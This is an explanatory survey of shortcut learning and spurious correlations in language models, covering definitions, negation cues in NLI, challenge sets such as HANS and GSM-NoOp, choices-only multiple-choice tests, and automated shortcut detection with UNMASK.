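# Spurious correlations and shortcut learning in large language models

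## What a shortcut is and how the kinds are classified

Shortcut learning is a fault in which a machine-learning model gives right answers for the wrong reason. The model relies on a cue that happens to correlate with the right answer, such as a word, a category name or a position in a list, and skips the reasoning the task's designers intended. The fault occurs in image recognition and medical imaging as well as in large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which read and write text as sequences of tokens (words or pieces of words).

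A *shortcut* is a decision rule that scores well on a benchmark (a standard test) but fails when the cue it relies on no longer goes with the right answer. This definition follows *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020). A *spurious correlation* is a link between an input feature and the right answer that holds in some data but is not part of what makes the answer right. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann and colleagues, 2024) connects the two formally. It defines a correlation as spurious if it links the target to a feature that is not relevant to the task. Under its definitions, a shortcut appears when a model bases its decisions on such a correlation. A shortcut is therefore a property of the model, and a dataset can contain many spurious correlations that a given model never uses.

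### A worked example: "not" and contradiction

In natural language inference (NLI), a model is given two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must decide whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it, or does neither. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) gives the example of the premise "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time" and the hypothesis "The differential will not grow". The correct answer, called the label, is "contradiction". During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until the model's answers match the labels on a large set of such pairs.

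Paid crowd workers wrote many of the hypotheses in the standard NLI datasets, and the easiest way to contradict a sentence is to negate it. In an example from *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025), *A boy in a large pool* becomes *Nobody is in a pool*. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) found in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* that "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" are strong indicators of contradiction. According to *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020), only 1,521 of the 206,175 pairs in one training set from MultiNLI, a widely used NLI dataset, combine one of those four words with the label "entailment" (the hypothesis follows). The correlation comes from how people made the data. Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021) note in *Causal Inference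 in Natural Language Processing* that it is absent from text that people produce under more natural conditions.

Suppose a model has learned the rule "if the hypothesis contains 'not', answer contradiction". The rule does well on an in-distribution test, whose data come from the same source as the training data, because "not" is correlated with contradiction there too. An out-of-distribution test uses data from a source where the correlations differ. *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (2018) describes a simple way to make one: append "and false is not true" to every hypothesis. The addition is a tautology, so the correct label doesn't change, but every hypothesis now contains "not". An example from *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) has the premise "Then he ran" and the hypothesis "He ran like an athlete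 and false is not true". These sentences don't contradict each other, but the rule still returns "contradiction". A challenge set is a test set on which a suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer.

A model can learn the rule through fine-tuning or in-context learning. Fine-tuning trains an already trained model further on a narrower set of data, which stores the rule in its weights. In-context learning leaves the weights unchanged, and the model works from instructions and a few worked examples, called demonstrations, in its prompt. If every demonstration containing "not" happens to be labeled "contradiction", the model can pick up the rule from the prompt alone.

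Shortcut learning is commonly called the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that the schoolteacher Wilhelm von Osten showed around Germany in the early 1900s. Hans tapped out the answers to sums with a hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst demonstrated that the horse was watching the questioner, whose posture and face changed as the taps reached the right number. Hans answered 50 of 56 questions correctly when he could see the questioner, but only 2 of 35 when blinders blocked his view. Von Osten had been giving the cue without knowing it. The blinders worked like an out-of-distribution test because they removed the cue without changing the difficulty of the sums.

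A toy experiment by Geirhos and colleagues shows why ordinary tests can miss shortcuts. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but fell to random guessing when the layout changed, because it had learned location and ignored shape. On the original layout, rules based on location, shape or the number of white pixels (moons are smaller) all give the same answers, so no amount of in-distribution testing can tell them apart. Shortcuts differ from overfitting, where a rule fits the training examples but fails even on new examples from the same source.

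### How two surveys sort the cues

Du, He and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding*, reviewed work on what now count as small models, mostly with under a billion weights, such as BERT and RoBERTa. Developers fine-tune such models for one task at a time, and the survey's four biases are kinds of cue that fine-tuning data contain:

- *Lexical bias*: certain words go with certain labels, as negation words do with contradiction.
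- *Overlap bias*: the model goes by the words that two texts share. In reading comprehension it matches words in the question to words in the passage and takes its answer from there.
- *Position bias*: the answer sits in a predictable place. If it always lies in the same sentence of each training passage, the model learns to look in that sentence.
- *Style bias*: the model goes by a manner of writing that has no bearing on the meaning, which an attacker can exploit by restyling a text.

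The list of shortcut types is longer for large models that work from a prompt. These models have preferences that no task-specific training has overwritten, and they can also pick up accidental patterns from a handful of demonstrations. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls the preferences, which are independent of the demonstrations, *instinctive* shortcuts and the patterns *acquired* shortcuts.

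Three of the four instinctive kinds come from *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (Fei, Hou and colleagues, 2023). Vanilla-label bias is a preference for a label name whatever the context, often because the name is a common word. Among some category names, for example, GPT-3 (2020) predicted the more frequent ones more often. Context-label bias comes from how the prompt is composed, including its order and format. Even dropping the colon from "Passage: text" can make results unstable. Domain-label bias comes from the subject matter. Medical descriptions mostly concern people with health problems, so a model choosing between "sick" and "healthy" leans towards "sick" because of the vocabulary alone. Song and colleagues added the fourth kind, reasoning-label bias, which is the tendency to jump to an answer without the intermediate steps. In their example, a model answering a question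 about the Olympics skips the necessary link, Japan, and still produces the desired answer.

There are six acquired kinds. A *lexicon* shortcut forms when a word such as "flowers" appears only in positive demonstrations and the model then labels a negative sentence about flowers positive. A *concept* shortcut extends this to a class of words. If the demonstrations that mention cities are all negative, the model also leans towards negative when the input mentions a city that none of them named. *Overlap* is the cue that Du and colleagues describe, in which the model treats shared words as a sign of entailment. *Position* concerns where content appears. For instance, the model may find an answer at the start of a passage but miss it when irrelevant text comes first. *Text style* covers cases such as a switch from standard to Shakespearean English, or a style that appears with one label in the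 demonstrations. *Group dynamics* means that the other items influence the choice, as when "A" is the answer to most demonstrations and the model answers "A" again.

The distinction between instinctive and acquired shortcuts is not sharp. Song and colleagues' survey classes context-label bias as instinctive. Fei and colleagues count a preference for the majority label among the demonstrations as part of that bias, but the survey classes the same preference as group dynamics, which is acquired. Another of the survey's examples of group dynamics, a model favouring an odd number because the other answer options are even, requires no demonstrations. Song and colleagues also expect the two groups to interact, with existing preferences making some patterns in the prompt easier to pick up.

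For reading experiments, it is often more useful to classify shortcuts by what the experimenter has to change to expose them. Changing the wording exposes *token bias*, in which a particular word or symbol in the input decides the answer, whatever the input means. *A Peek into Token Bias* (Jiang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) calls a model token-biased when its answers shift in a predictable direction under systematic changes of wording that leave the logic intact. The paper shows GPT-4, a 2023 model, solving a probability puzzle when the demonstration is a famous textbook problem about a woman named Linda, and failing when the demonstration features "Bob" instead. *Label bias* is a preference for certain answer names, including option letters, that exists before the model takes the content into account. *Position bias* means that the model gives different answers to the same content when only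 its order or place changes.

The literature does not use these names consistently. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) use "token bias" in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* to mean a model's prior preference for option letters such as A or C, which is a label bias in the sense just given. They distinguish it from position bias. Separating the two takes some experimental care because the letter B normally labels the second option.

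| Kind in Song and colleagues | Group | Counterpart in Du and colleagues | Closest of the three biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla-label | Instinctive | None | Label |
| Context-label | Instinctive | None | Label or position, depending on what in the prompt changes |
| Domain-label | Instinctive | None | Label, set off by the topic's vocabulary |
| Reasoning-label | Instinctive | None | No close match |
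| Lexicon | Acquired | Lexical | Token |
| Concept | Acquired | None | Token, for a class of words |
| Overlap | Acquired | Overlap | Token, for words that two texts share |
| Position | Acquired | Position | Position |
| Text style | Acquired | Style | Token, spread over the whole wording |
| Group dynamics | Acquired | None | Mostly label |

Reasoning-label bias resists the scheme because a skipped step need not depend on any one word, name or place.

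### Three families of remedy

Data-centric mitigation changes the training data, for instance by removing or adding examples until the cue no longer predicts the label. Model-centric mitigation changes the model's training objective, its internal components, or the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers. Prompt-centric mitigation changes only the prompt, by masking the cue, reordering the options, or asking for written reasoning before the answer.

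Du and colleagues used the data-centric and model-centric families, which suit models that someone will fine-tune anyway. Song and colleagues added the prompt-centric family for models whose users cannot or will not retrain them. "Model-centric" refers mainly to new training objectives in the earlier survey, but to pruning and calibration in the later one. Pruning switches off components of a model, and calibration corrects its answer probabilities for the preference it shows before seeing the content.

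### Which correlations are spurious?

Researchers disagree about how to tell a spurious correlation from a legitimate one. In statistics, a spurious correlation is one without causation, arising by coincidence or through a third factor. Few machine learning papers use this definition. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, coded 287 papers and found 12 that relied on a causal definition. In far more, a correlation counted as spurious because it fails to generalise (126 papers), is irrelevant to the task (104), does social or medical harm (80) or is not one a human would use (53). Some papers used several of these criteria.

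The strength of a correlation also does not determine whether it is spurious. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (Ye et al., 2024) defines a spurious attribute as one that does not predict the label, but Steinmann and colleagues object that a spurious correlation can be perfect. The NLI data behind the swimming-pool example support this objection, because every hypothesis containing the words "nobody is" is labeled "contradiction".

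Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) take the most radical position in *Competency Problems*, arguing that no single feature in a test of language understanding should carry any information about the label. Formally, $p(y \mid x_i)$, the probability of label $y$ given that word $x_i$ is present, should be the same for every label. The rule applies equally to "not" in NLI and "amazing" in a film review. "Amazing" does go with praise in real reviews, but a competent reader does not judge by the word alone, because it can also be negated or used sarcastically.

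They also show why real datasets break the rule. Suppose there are two labels, and that people who collect examples discard a fraction $r$ of the negative ones that contain "amazing". For every positive example with the word, $1-r$ negative ones survive, so

$$p(\text{positive} \mid \text{amazing}) = \frac{1}{2-r}.$$

With no discarding this is one half, and it rises to 1 as $r$ does. Collecting more data in the same way leaves the imbalance in place and makes it easier to detect. The test statistic is

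$$z = \frac{\hat{p} - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}},$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the observed share of a label among the $n$ occurrences of a word and $p_0$ the share expected without bias. With three labels, a word that goes with one of them 36% of the time instead of 33% is invisible in 100 occurrences ($z \approx 0.6$) and conspicuous in 10,000 ($z \approx 5.7$). Applied to the roughly 28,000 distinct words of SNLI, another large NLI dataset, the test flagged many more than earlier methods had, including words as bland as "for" and "there". These slight imbalances mattered to a model. In ALBERT, a small model fine-tuned on SNLI, the flagged words raised the probability of the associated label by 8 to 15 percentage points more than words with low scores did.

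However, balancing single words would not be enough to stop shortcuts. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, construct a four-phrase training set in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word occurs once with each label, so the set satisfies Gardner and colleagues' rule. A model can still memorise that "very good" is positive and then get "not very good" wrong. They also doubt that the rule is desirable, because some of the associations it removes are reasonable defaults. For example, people are usually happy to receive a gift, and a reader with no further context should assume so.

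Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, accepts that single words nearly always carry information about labels but argues that these correlations should not all be treated alike. For example, a dataset might contain the review "the pizza was amazing", with both "pizza" and "amazing" correlated with positive labels. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the review positive, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" does not. The label is invariant to "pizza", so that word's correlation with the label has to come from somewhere else, such as reviewers who like pizza, and may not hold for other reviewers.

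A small artificial grammar illustrates this precisely. The parameter $\alpha$ sets how strongly pizza is associated with praise and sushi with complaint, so that a sentence about pizza is positive with probability $(1+\alpha)/2$, and setting $\alpha$ to zero removes the correlation. The grammar also lets a writer express praise either plainly ("was delicious") or by negation ("wasn't disappointing"), and complaint likewise. The verb phrase and the adjective both become uninformative only if writers use negation in exactly half of the positive sentences and half of the negative ones, which no natural text does. Even then, the sentiment still depends on both, because deleting the "n't" reverses it. Being informative about the label and being a cause of it are therefore separate properties, and a word can have either one alone. Eisenstein concludes that a correlation must involve a statistical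 link to be spurious in the causal sense, but that the link alone does not make it spurious, and that distinguishing spurious correlations from others requires knowledge of the task.

Joshi and colleagues express the causal idea as two quantities. A feature's *probability of necessity* is the chance that replacing the feature with something else that fits the sentence would change the label. Its *probability of sufficiency* is the chance that adding the feature to an example with a different label would produce the label in question. A director's name in a film review scores low on both, so a good model should ignore it. "Not" in NLI scores high on necessity because removing it from "The differential will not grow" removes the contradiction, but it scores low on sufficiency because plenty of sentences contain "not" and contradict nothing. A good model has to use the word, but the rule in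 the worked example is a shortcut because it uses nothing else.

Part of the disagreement is over purpose. Gardner and colleagues accept that a working sentiment classifier may benefit from using "amazing", and they intend their rule for datasets meant to test understanding. The causal view is more useful as a general account of which correlations endanger a model, because itferentiates the director's name from the negation word, which a count of labels cannot do. It also has limits. Joshi and colleagues measure spuriousness as one minus the probability of sufficiency, and they admit that on a strict reading this makes nearly every word spurious, since context can modify any of them. Eisenstein adds that neither statistical balance nor causal invariance gives a reason to distrust "not" more than the adjective it negates.

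The distinction also affects how one tests for a shortcut. If the feature is irrelevant, the tester can simply swap it and see whether the answer changes. But changing a cue such as "not", or the word overlap between premise and hypothesis, often should change the answer, so the tester has to hold the cue fixed and change the rest of the sentence, which introduces new difficulties. Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on MultiNLI and gave it pairs with high word overlap in which the hypothesis does not follow from the premise. It got 93.6% right when the pairs came from MultiNLI and 56.2% when they came from HANS, a challenge set for the overlap shortcut. HANS uses constructions that are rare in MultiNLI, such as the passive voice, so some of that gap may reflect unfamiliar grammar rather than reliance on overlap.

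## Evidence from removing or altering parts of test questions

Researchers change test questions to expose shortcuts that ordinary tests miss. Some delete a part that should be necessary for answering and check whether the model still answers correctly. Others rewrite questions to build challenge sets.

### Deleting the part a solver should need

In NLI, one sentence alone should not reveal the label. Gururangan and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on hypotheses without their premises. It was right on about 67% of SNLI and 53% of MultiNLI, while always guessing the most common label scores about 35% on either dataset. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues ran the same test on ten datasets in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018). Their classifier did better than guessing the most common label on six of them and reached 69% on SNLI.

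Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, first removed parts of test questions and then altered them. Each question gives a claim and a reason, and the test-taker must choose which of two unstated assumptions connects them, so random guessing scores 50%. BERT's best score was 77%, three points below untrained people, but it reached 71% when it was given only the two assumptions, partly because of words such as "not". Niven and Kao then negated each claim and swapped the right and wrong assumptions, so that every such cue was spread evenly over both answers. BERT's score fell to chance. This showed that BERT relied on the cues even when it had the whole argument, which the deletion alone could not show.

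These classifiers learned the cues from thousands of training examples. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) tested 12 language models without giving them such training. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, had to choose among the answer options of a multiple-choice question without seeing the question. The options came from 1,000 questions each in ARC (grade-school science), MMLU (college subjects) and Super GPQA (graduate subjects). Every model scored well above chance. GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC, where most questions have four options and a random guess is right about a quarter of the time.

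Reasoning before answering improved accuracy in 15 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark when the model saw only the answer choices, compared with at least 25 of 36 when it also saw the question. Raising GPT-5 Mini's reasoning effort from low to high made its reasoning much longer but improved its choices-only score only slightly.

The models' written reasoning gives some idea of how they answered without the question. Balepur and colleagues sorted 180 of these traces, from three models on ARC, by strategy. Some strategies were shallow, such as picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often the models used knowledge: they recalled facts about the options, ruled out false ones (spiders don't eat grass), identified three of the options as non-renewable resources, or guessed the missing question and answered that. The guessed question matched the real one 83% of the time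 on ARC and 77% on MMLU when the models chose the right option, but only 9% and 13% of the time when they chose the wrong one. Traces that used shallow cues were more likely to end in a wrong answer.

This weakens the usual inference that a model that succeeds on partial input is using a shortcut. A model that can answer without the question may still use the question when it has it. The skill it uses to answer without the question may also be one that the benchmark was meant to measure, much as a student with partial knowledge rules out two options and guesses between the rest. The traces call for caution because a model's written reasoning need not reflect how it arrived at its answer, but they did pass some basic checks. For example, GPT-5 could predict a model's choice from its trace more than 90% of the time, and when the researchers planted cues in the options, the models mentioned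 them in their traces. Leaked test questions could also explain some of the successful guesses, although no guess reproduced the original wording exactly.

One ARC question contained a shortcut that researchers removed by changing one answer option. The question asked which of a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, one that gives off heat. Given only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the engine, as the only thing that doesn't belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is also a correct answer, the model chose the glass bottle as the odd one out, which was wrong.

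Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) turned this distinction into an automatic check in *BenchMarker*. Three models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet) try to answer from the options alone and then guess the question, and the majority vote decides the result. The check flags an item as having a shortcut only if the models choose correctly and their guessed question differs in meaning from the real one. With GPT-5 judging whether the two questions match, the verdicts agreed with human ones on 82% of items. An audit of 12 benchmarks flagged 21% of the questions in one of them. The criterion is rather blunt, because a model would also trigger the flag if it used its knowledge of biology to eliminate three false statements without working out the question. The 2025 paper counts that strategy among the less worrying ones.

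Deletion tests can also miss a shortcut. The overlap shortcut, for example, depends on a cue that neither sentence contains on its own, so detecting it requires the other design.

### HANS and Shortcut Suite

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) built HANS for their paper *Right for the Wrong Reasons*. It targets three increasingly specific rules that a model might use to conclude that a premise entails a hypothesis:

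- *Lexical overlap*: every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise. "The actor was encouraged by the lawyer" does not entail "The actor encouraged the lawyer".
- *Subsequence*: the hypothesis is an unbroken run of words from the premise. "The authors in front of the senators contacted the artists" does not entail "The senators contacted the artists".
- *Constituent*: the hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise. "Unless the president saw the professor, the student waited" does not entail "The student waited".

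Half of the HANS pairs are true entailments, and all three rules give the right answer on these, so a model that always follows the rules scores 50%. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) tested BERT fine-tuned on MultiNLI, which scored about 52%, and RoBERTa, a model of similar size with more pretraining, which scored about 74%. Some training methods raise these scores.

In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) applied the test to prompted chatbots. Their Shortcut Suite covers the three HANS rules and three other shortcuts, based on negation, position and style. To test these other three, they altered MultiNLI pairs. For negation, they appended tautologies to the hypothesis, as the earlier stress tests had done. For position, they added phrases like "red is red" five times at varying places in the premise, and for style they rewrote the premise in Biblical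 English. They compared zero-shot prompts (no examples) and few-shot prompts (three demonstrations), each with and without a chain of thought. Some of the largest failures were on constituent pairs in which the premise does not entail the hypothesis. The table gives the percentage of these pairs that each model got right, along with its score on unaltered MultiNLI questions.

| Model | Unaltered, zero-shot | Zero-shot | Few-shot | Zero-shot, chain of thought | Few-shot, chain of thought |
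|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 85.6 | 80.0 | 92.0 | 94.0 | 88.0 |
| Gemini-Pro | 76.2 | 47.2 | 30.4 | 58.9 | 37.0 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 56.7 | 40.2 | 9.3 | 35.3 | 22.0 |
| LLaMA2-Chat-70B | 57.7 | 34.9 | 1.6 | 25.3 | 38.4 |
| LLaMA2-Chat-13B | 54.3 | 0.8 | 12.1 | 41.7 | 32.6 |
| LLaMA2-Chat-7B | 42.1 | 25.4 | 33.1 | 34.1 | 42.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 49.4 | 75.9 | 48.0 | 58.4 | 32.3 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 40.0 | 14.6 | 0.0 | 28.0 | 20.0 |
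| Mean of the eight | 57.8 | 39.9 | 28.3 | 47.0 | 39.1 |

On average, demonstrations worsened the results and a chain of thought improved them. Yuan and colleagues conclude that written reasoning notably reduces reliance on shortcuts, but the negation results suggest a smaller effect. Without demonstrations, a chain of thought raised the eight models' mean accuracy on the negation set from 45% to 51%, but it also raised their accuracy on unaltered questions from 58% to 63%. The gap between the two hardly changed, so most of that gain seems to reflect better performance in general. The shortcut can also appear in the reasoning itself. Given "The manager near the professor recommended the bankers", Gemini-Pro wrote that the premise stated that the professor recommended the bankers, and then answered "entailment".

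The claim that larger models use shortcuts more is also weakly supported. It fits the few-shot LLaMA2 results, which get steadily worse from 7B to 70B. But without demonstrations, the middle-sized model does worst of the three, and GPT-4 beats all of them.

A low score on such a set does not prove that a model used the shortcut. With few-shot prompts, ChatGLM3-6B labelled every HANS pair an entailment, so it got 100% of the true entailments and none of the rest, as the overlap rule predicts. But it scored 35.6% on the unaltered three-way questions, barely above chance, so it may have favoured one label regardless of the question. Results on the negation set are similarly ambiguous. GPT-4's zero-shot accuracy fell from 85.6% to 54.3% when the hypotheses contained the extra negation, which suggests that it used the "not" shortcut. But its accuracy also fell to 67.4% on the position set, where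 the added phrases contain no negation, so some of the loss on the negation set may come from adding strange and irrelevant text rather than from the negation itself.

### New numbers and irrelevant clauses in arithmetic

Arithmetic problems are easier to alter because a program can recompute the answer. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school word problems, into templates with slots for names and numbers. They generated 50 variants of each and tested 25 models. Every model's average accuracy was lower on the variants than on the originals. Changing the names lowered accuracy only a little, while changing the numbers lowered it more. The researchers suspected that some of the original questions had leaked into training data, and proposed that the models were copying solution steps they had seen before.

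GSM-NoOp adds a clause to math problems that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and five of the last day's kiwis are smaller than average. Their size doesn't change the total, yet models subtracted the five. Such clauses cut accuracy by up to 65%, and o1-preview, an early reasoning model, lost about 17 points. Showing models worked examples with similar irrelevant clauses did not fix the problem. The behaviour fits a shortcut well, because nearly every number in ordinary school problems matters, so using all of them usually works but fails when one is irrelevant.

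The evidence from changed numbers is weaker than it first appeared. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran 20 of the open models with a statistical method that accounts for differences in difficulty between templates, and found a significant change in only 8. The variants also contained larger numbers than the originals, contrary to what Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported, and correcting for number size removed the effect in 4 of the 8. The remaining causes varied by model. Phi-2's drop disappeared when it could write code to do the arithmetic, which points to poor calculation. Gemma-2b's disappeared when the prompt made it list the given quantities first, which suggests that it had been mixing up what each number referred to. Patterns learned from training data were the best explanation they found for only two models, Gemma-2-9b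 and Mathstral-7B.

A non-significant result with 100 original questions does not rule out a small real drop. All 25 models' scores moved in the same direction, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the models all faced the same harder numbers. The re-evaluation left out the irrelevant clauses and covered no model above 30 billion parameters, so the kiwi result still stands for the models of 2024, though it is weak evidence about those of 2026.

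### Likely answers and skipped steps

A model can also rely on how plausible an answer looks. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) predicts this because developers train language models to predict the next token. Even when a task has exactly one right answer, a model should do better if that answer is a likely piece of text. The paper tests this with shift ciphers, which move each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so a shift of 1 turns "How are you?" into "Ipx bsf zpv?". GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages when the hidden sentence was likely and 13% when it was unlikely, though the decoding procedure is the same for both. It also did far better with a shift of 13, which people use online to hide spoilers, than with rarer shifts.

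A follow-up, *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024), used single encoded words to separate memory from reasoning. If a model decodes by counting through the alphabet and sometimes slips, its accuracy should fall as the shift gets longer. If it remembers a familiar cipher, accuracy should jump at a shift of 13. GPT-4 showed both patterns, and changing only the likelihood of the hidden word moved its accuracy between 26% and 70%. Training for reasoning improved performance but did not remove the advantage for likely text. In *When a Language Model Is Optimized for Reasoning, Does It Still Show Embers of Autoregression?* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues found that o1-preview decoded 92% of the most likely sentences and 47% of the least likely.

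When a question requires several steps, a model can skip the intermediate ones, a problem called reasoning-label bias. For example, a model asked to name the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands can answer "Paris" without identifying France, because "Eiffel Tower" and "Paris" occur together so often. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) surveys studies that look inside models for the missing step. In one of these, Yang and colleagues used Patchscopes, a tool that translates a model's internal activations into words. They found a representation of the intermediate item (France, in this example) when the model worked through a question, but not when the question was open to the shortcut. When they excluded questions with such direct associations, accuracy fell by nearly a factor of three.

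Pan and colleagues also describe work on multi-step arithmetic in which models treated operations such as subtraction as if order did not matter. The shortcut worked while problems followed a fixed template but failed once the experimenters shuffled the premises. These results apply to answers that models give without writing out their steps. Fine-tuning on suitable examples changed this behavior in some models, which then retrieved the intermediate items in sequence.

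*Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) tests seven open reasoning models, with 14 to 120 billion parameters, on puzzles that ask whether any assignment of true and false values can satisfy a set of clauses. A model can get a deceptively high score by answering "satisfiable" too often, much as ChatGLM3-6B did with "entailment", so the test also requires an assignment that works. The puzzle generator varies the clauses that determine the answer separately from the irrelevant ones, so the experimenters can tell whether a model has difficulty with the reasoning or is distracted by irrelevant clauses.

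### Both designs on the models of 2026

Researchers often generate test questions by program to guard against memorisation, but this can introduce new shortcuts. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) examines CLADDER, a generator of yes/no questions about cause and effect. Each question describes which variables influence which others, gives some probabilities, and asks, for example, whether doing X would make Y more likely. Recent reasoning models get over 90% right.

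Clarke and colleagues first showed that it is possible to do well on the questions without causal reasoning. They trained a random forest, a simple classifier made of many decision trees, on surface features such as the question's length, its first two probabilities and whether it contains "increase". The classifier scored 87%. When they then removed the background and the description of what influences what from the questions, five leading models' scores fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. When they removed probabilities, which made the answer impossible to calculate, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. Irrelevant words could also change the answers. GPT-5.2 got one question right every time, but nearly always got it wrong after they deleted "hard" from "hard-working". On CounterBench, an independent benchmark with similar questions, every leading model they tried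 scored about 50%, which is chance.

They conclude that the models have most likely learned CLADDER's patterns from copies of its data online. Their evidence that the models don't use formal causal reasoning is fairly strong, but their figures fit less well with the explanation that the models learned CLADDER's patterns instead. On questions about collider bias, the official answer depends only on whether the question contains "not". The random forest learned this pattern and scored 100%. GPT-5.6 Sol, with reasoning switched on, scored about 70%, though GPT-5.5 scored 94.5%. The random forest also scored 79% on CounterBench, which it was not trained on, so the two benchmarks share surface patterns that the large models were not using.

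Some of the above-chance guessing may be legitimate inference, as in the multiple-choice tests. In many CLADDER stories the direction of the effect never changes, so a model with some general knowledge can guess it from the subject. Without the description of the variables, a model may also reasonably assume that they are arranged in the simplest way, in which case comparing two probabilities is the right method.

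### Shortcuts or ordinary errors?

A model that fails an altered question may have followed a misleading cue or made a random error. Repeating each question helps distinguish the two. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that people find easy, grouped into 136 families of four. The questions in a family test the same skill with different names, layouts or details. Each of 18 models answered every question six times.

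The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also computed a stricter score, the probability that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly four times each. If it got a question right $c$ times out of six, the chance that four of those six answers, drawn at random, are all correct is

$$\text{pass}^4 = \binom{c}{4}\Big/\binom{6}{4},$$

and the score for the family is the product over its four questions. A single slip is costly. A model that gets three questions right every time and the fourth five times out of six has answered 96% correctly, yet its score for the family is one third. On this measure the top five averaged 85.8%, from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

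A model that lacked a skill should fail all four questions in a family, but this rarely happened. Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any error had errors on just one question. A model that relied on a shortcut should consistently fail the variant where the cue misleads and pass the others, and several models might fail the same variant. The results partly fit this pattern. About half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed all six times, and different models tended to fail the same question. In one spatial-reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while the other three variants caused almost no failures.

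Most of the errors, however, do not appear to come from shortcuts. About 73% of the wrong answers were mistakes in reading an image, such as miscounting objects or misjudging the direction of an arrow. Such mistakes can occur without a shortcut even when every model makes them every time, as can happen with an image of keys that partly hide one another. In 8% of wrong answers, the model answered the familiar version of a question or accepted a false premise, for instance by giving the textbook solution to a riddle whose crucial condition had changed. These are the clearest candidates for shortcuts, and they resemble the "Linda" and "Bob" failures of GPT-4. The percentages are approximate because another model, Claude Fable 5.2, assigned the causes, but a second judge found a nearly identical share of visual errors.

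The other half of the shortfall came from questions that a model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong. Random variation explains much of this inconsistency better than a fixed rule does, and more reasoning reduces it on text tasks. On mathematical and symbolic tasks, which include cipher-like string manipulation, Gemini 4 Carbon's strict score rose from 55.1% with low reasoning effort to 97.5% with high effort. On vision tasks, it rose by only 3 points.

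The exam's writers also kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed, so the error rates do not carry over to everyday use. People took only the first question of each family, once and without tools. They got 90.8% of those in the final set right, less than the best models get on a single try. Nobody measured how people would do on 16 attempts in a row.

### Searching for shortcuts that nobody has named

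To build any of these tests, someone must first suspect that a particular feature, such as word overlap or an irrelevant detail about kiwis, affects a model's answers. Ravuru and Srivastava designed UNMASK to find candidate features automatically and then check whether a given classifier uses them.

A language model first reads batches of training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, such as "the hypothesis contains a negation word". It writes each pattern as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any input. The system can therefore run the patterns over the whole training set, discard near-duplicates and test which ones are associated with a particular label. The system keeps a pattern only if the association also holds in a separate portion of the data.

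At this point the system knows only about the data. In MultiNLI, the odds of "contradiction" are 2.86 times as high when "never" is present, but a model trained on MultiNLI need not make use of that. UNMASK therefore looks at examples where the pattern is present and the associated label is wrong, and asks whether the classifier predicts that label unusually often. If it does, GPT-4o edits some of the inputs to remove the pattern while keeping the relation between the sentences. The code confirms that the pattern has gone, and another model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the correct label has not changed. For each pair the system calculates

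$$\Delta p = p(y \mid x_{\text{edited}}) - p(y \mid x),$$

where $y$ is the label that goes with the pattern. UNMASK counts the pattern as a shortcut that the model uses if removing it lowers this probability by more than 3 percentage points on average and the change is statistically significant.

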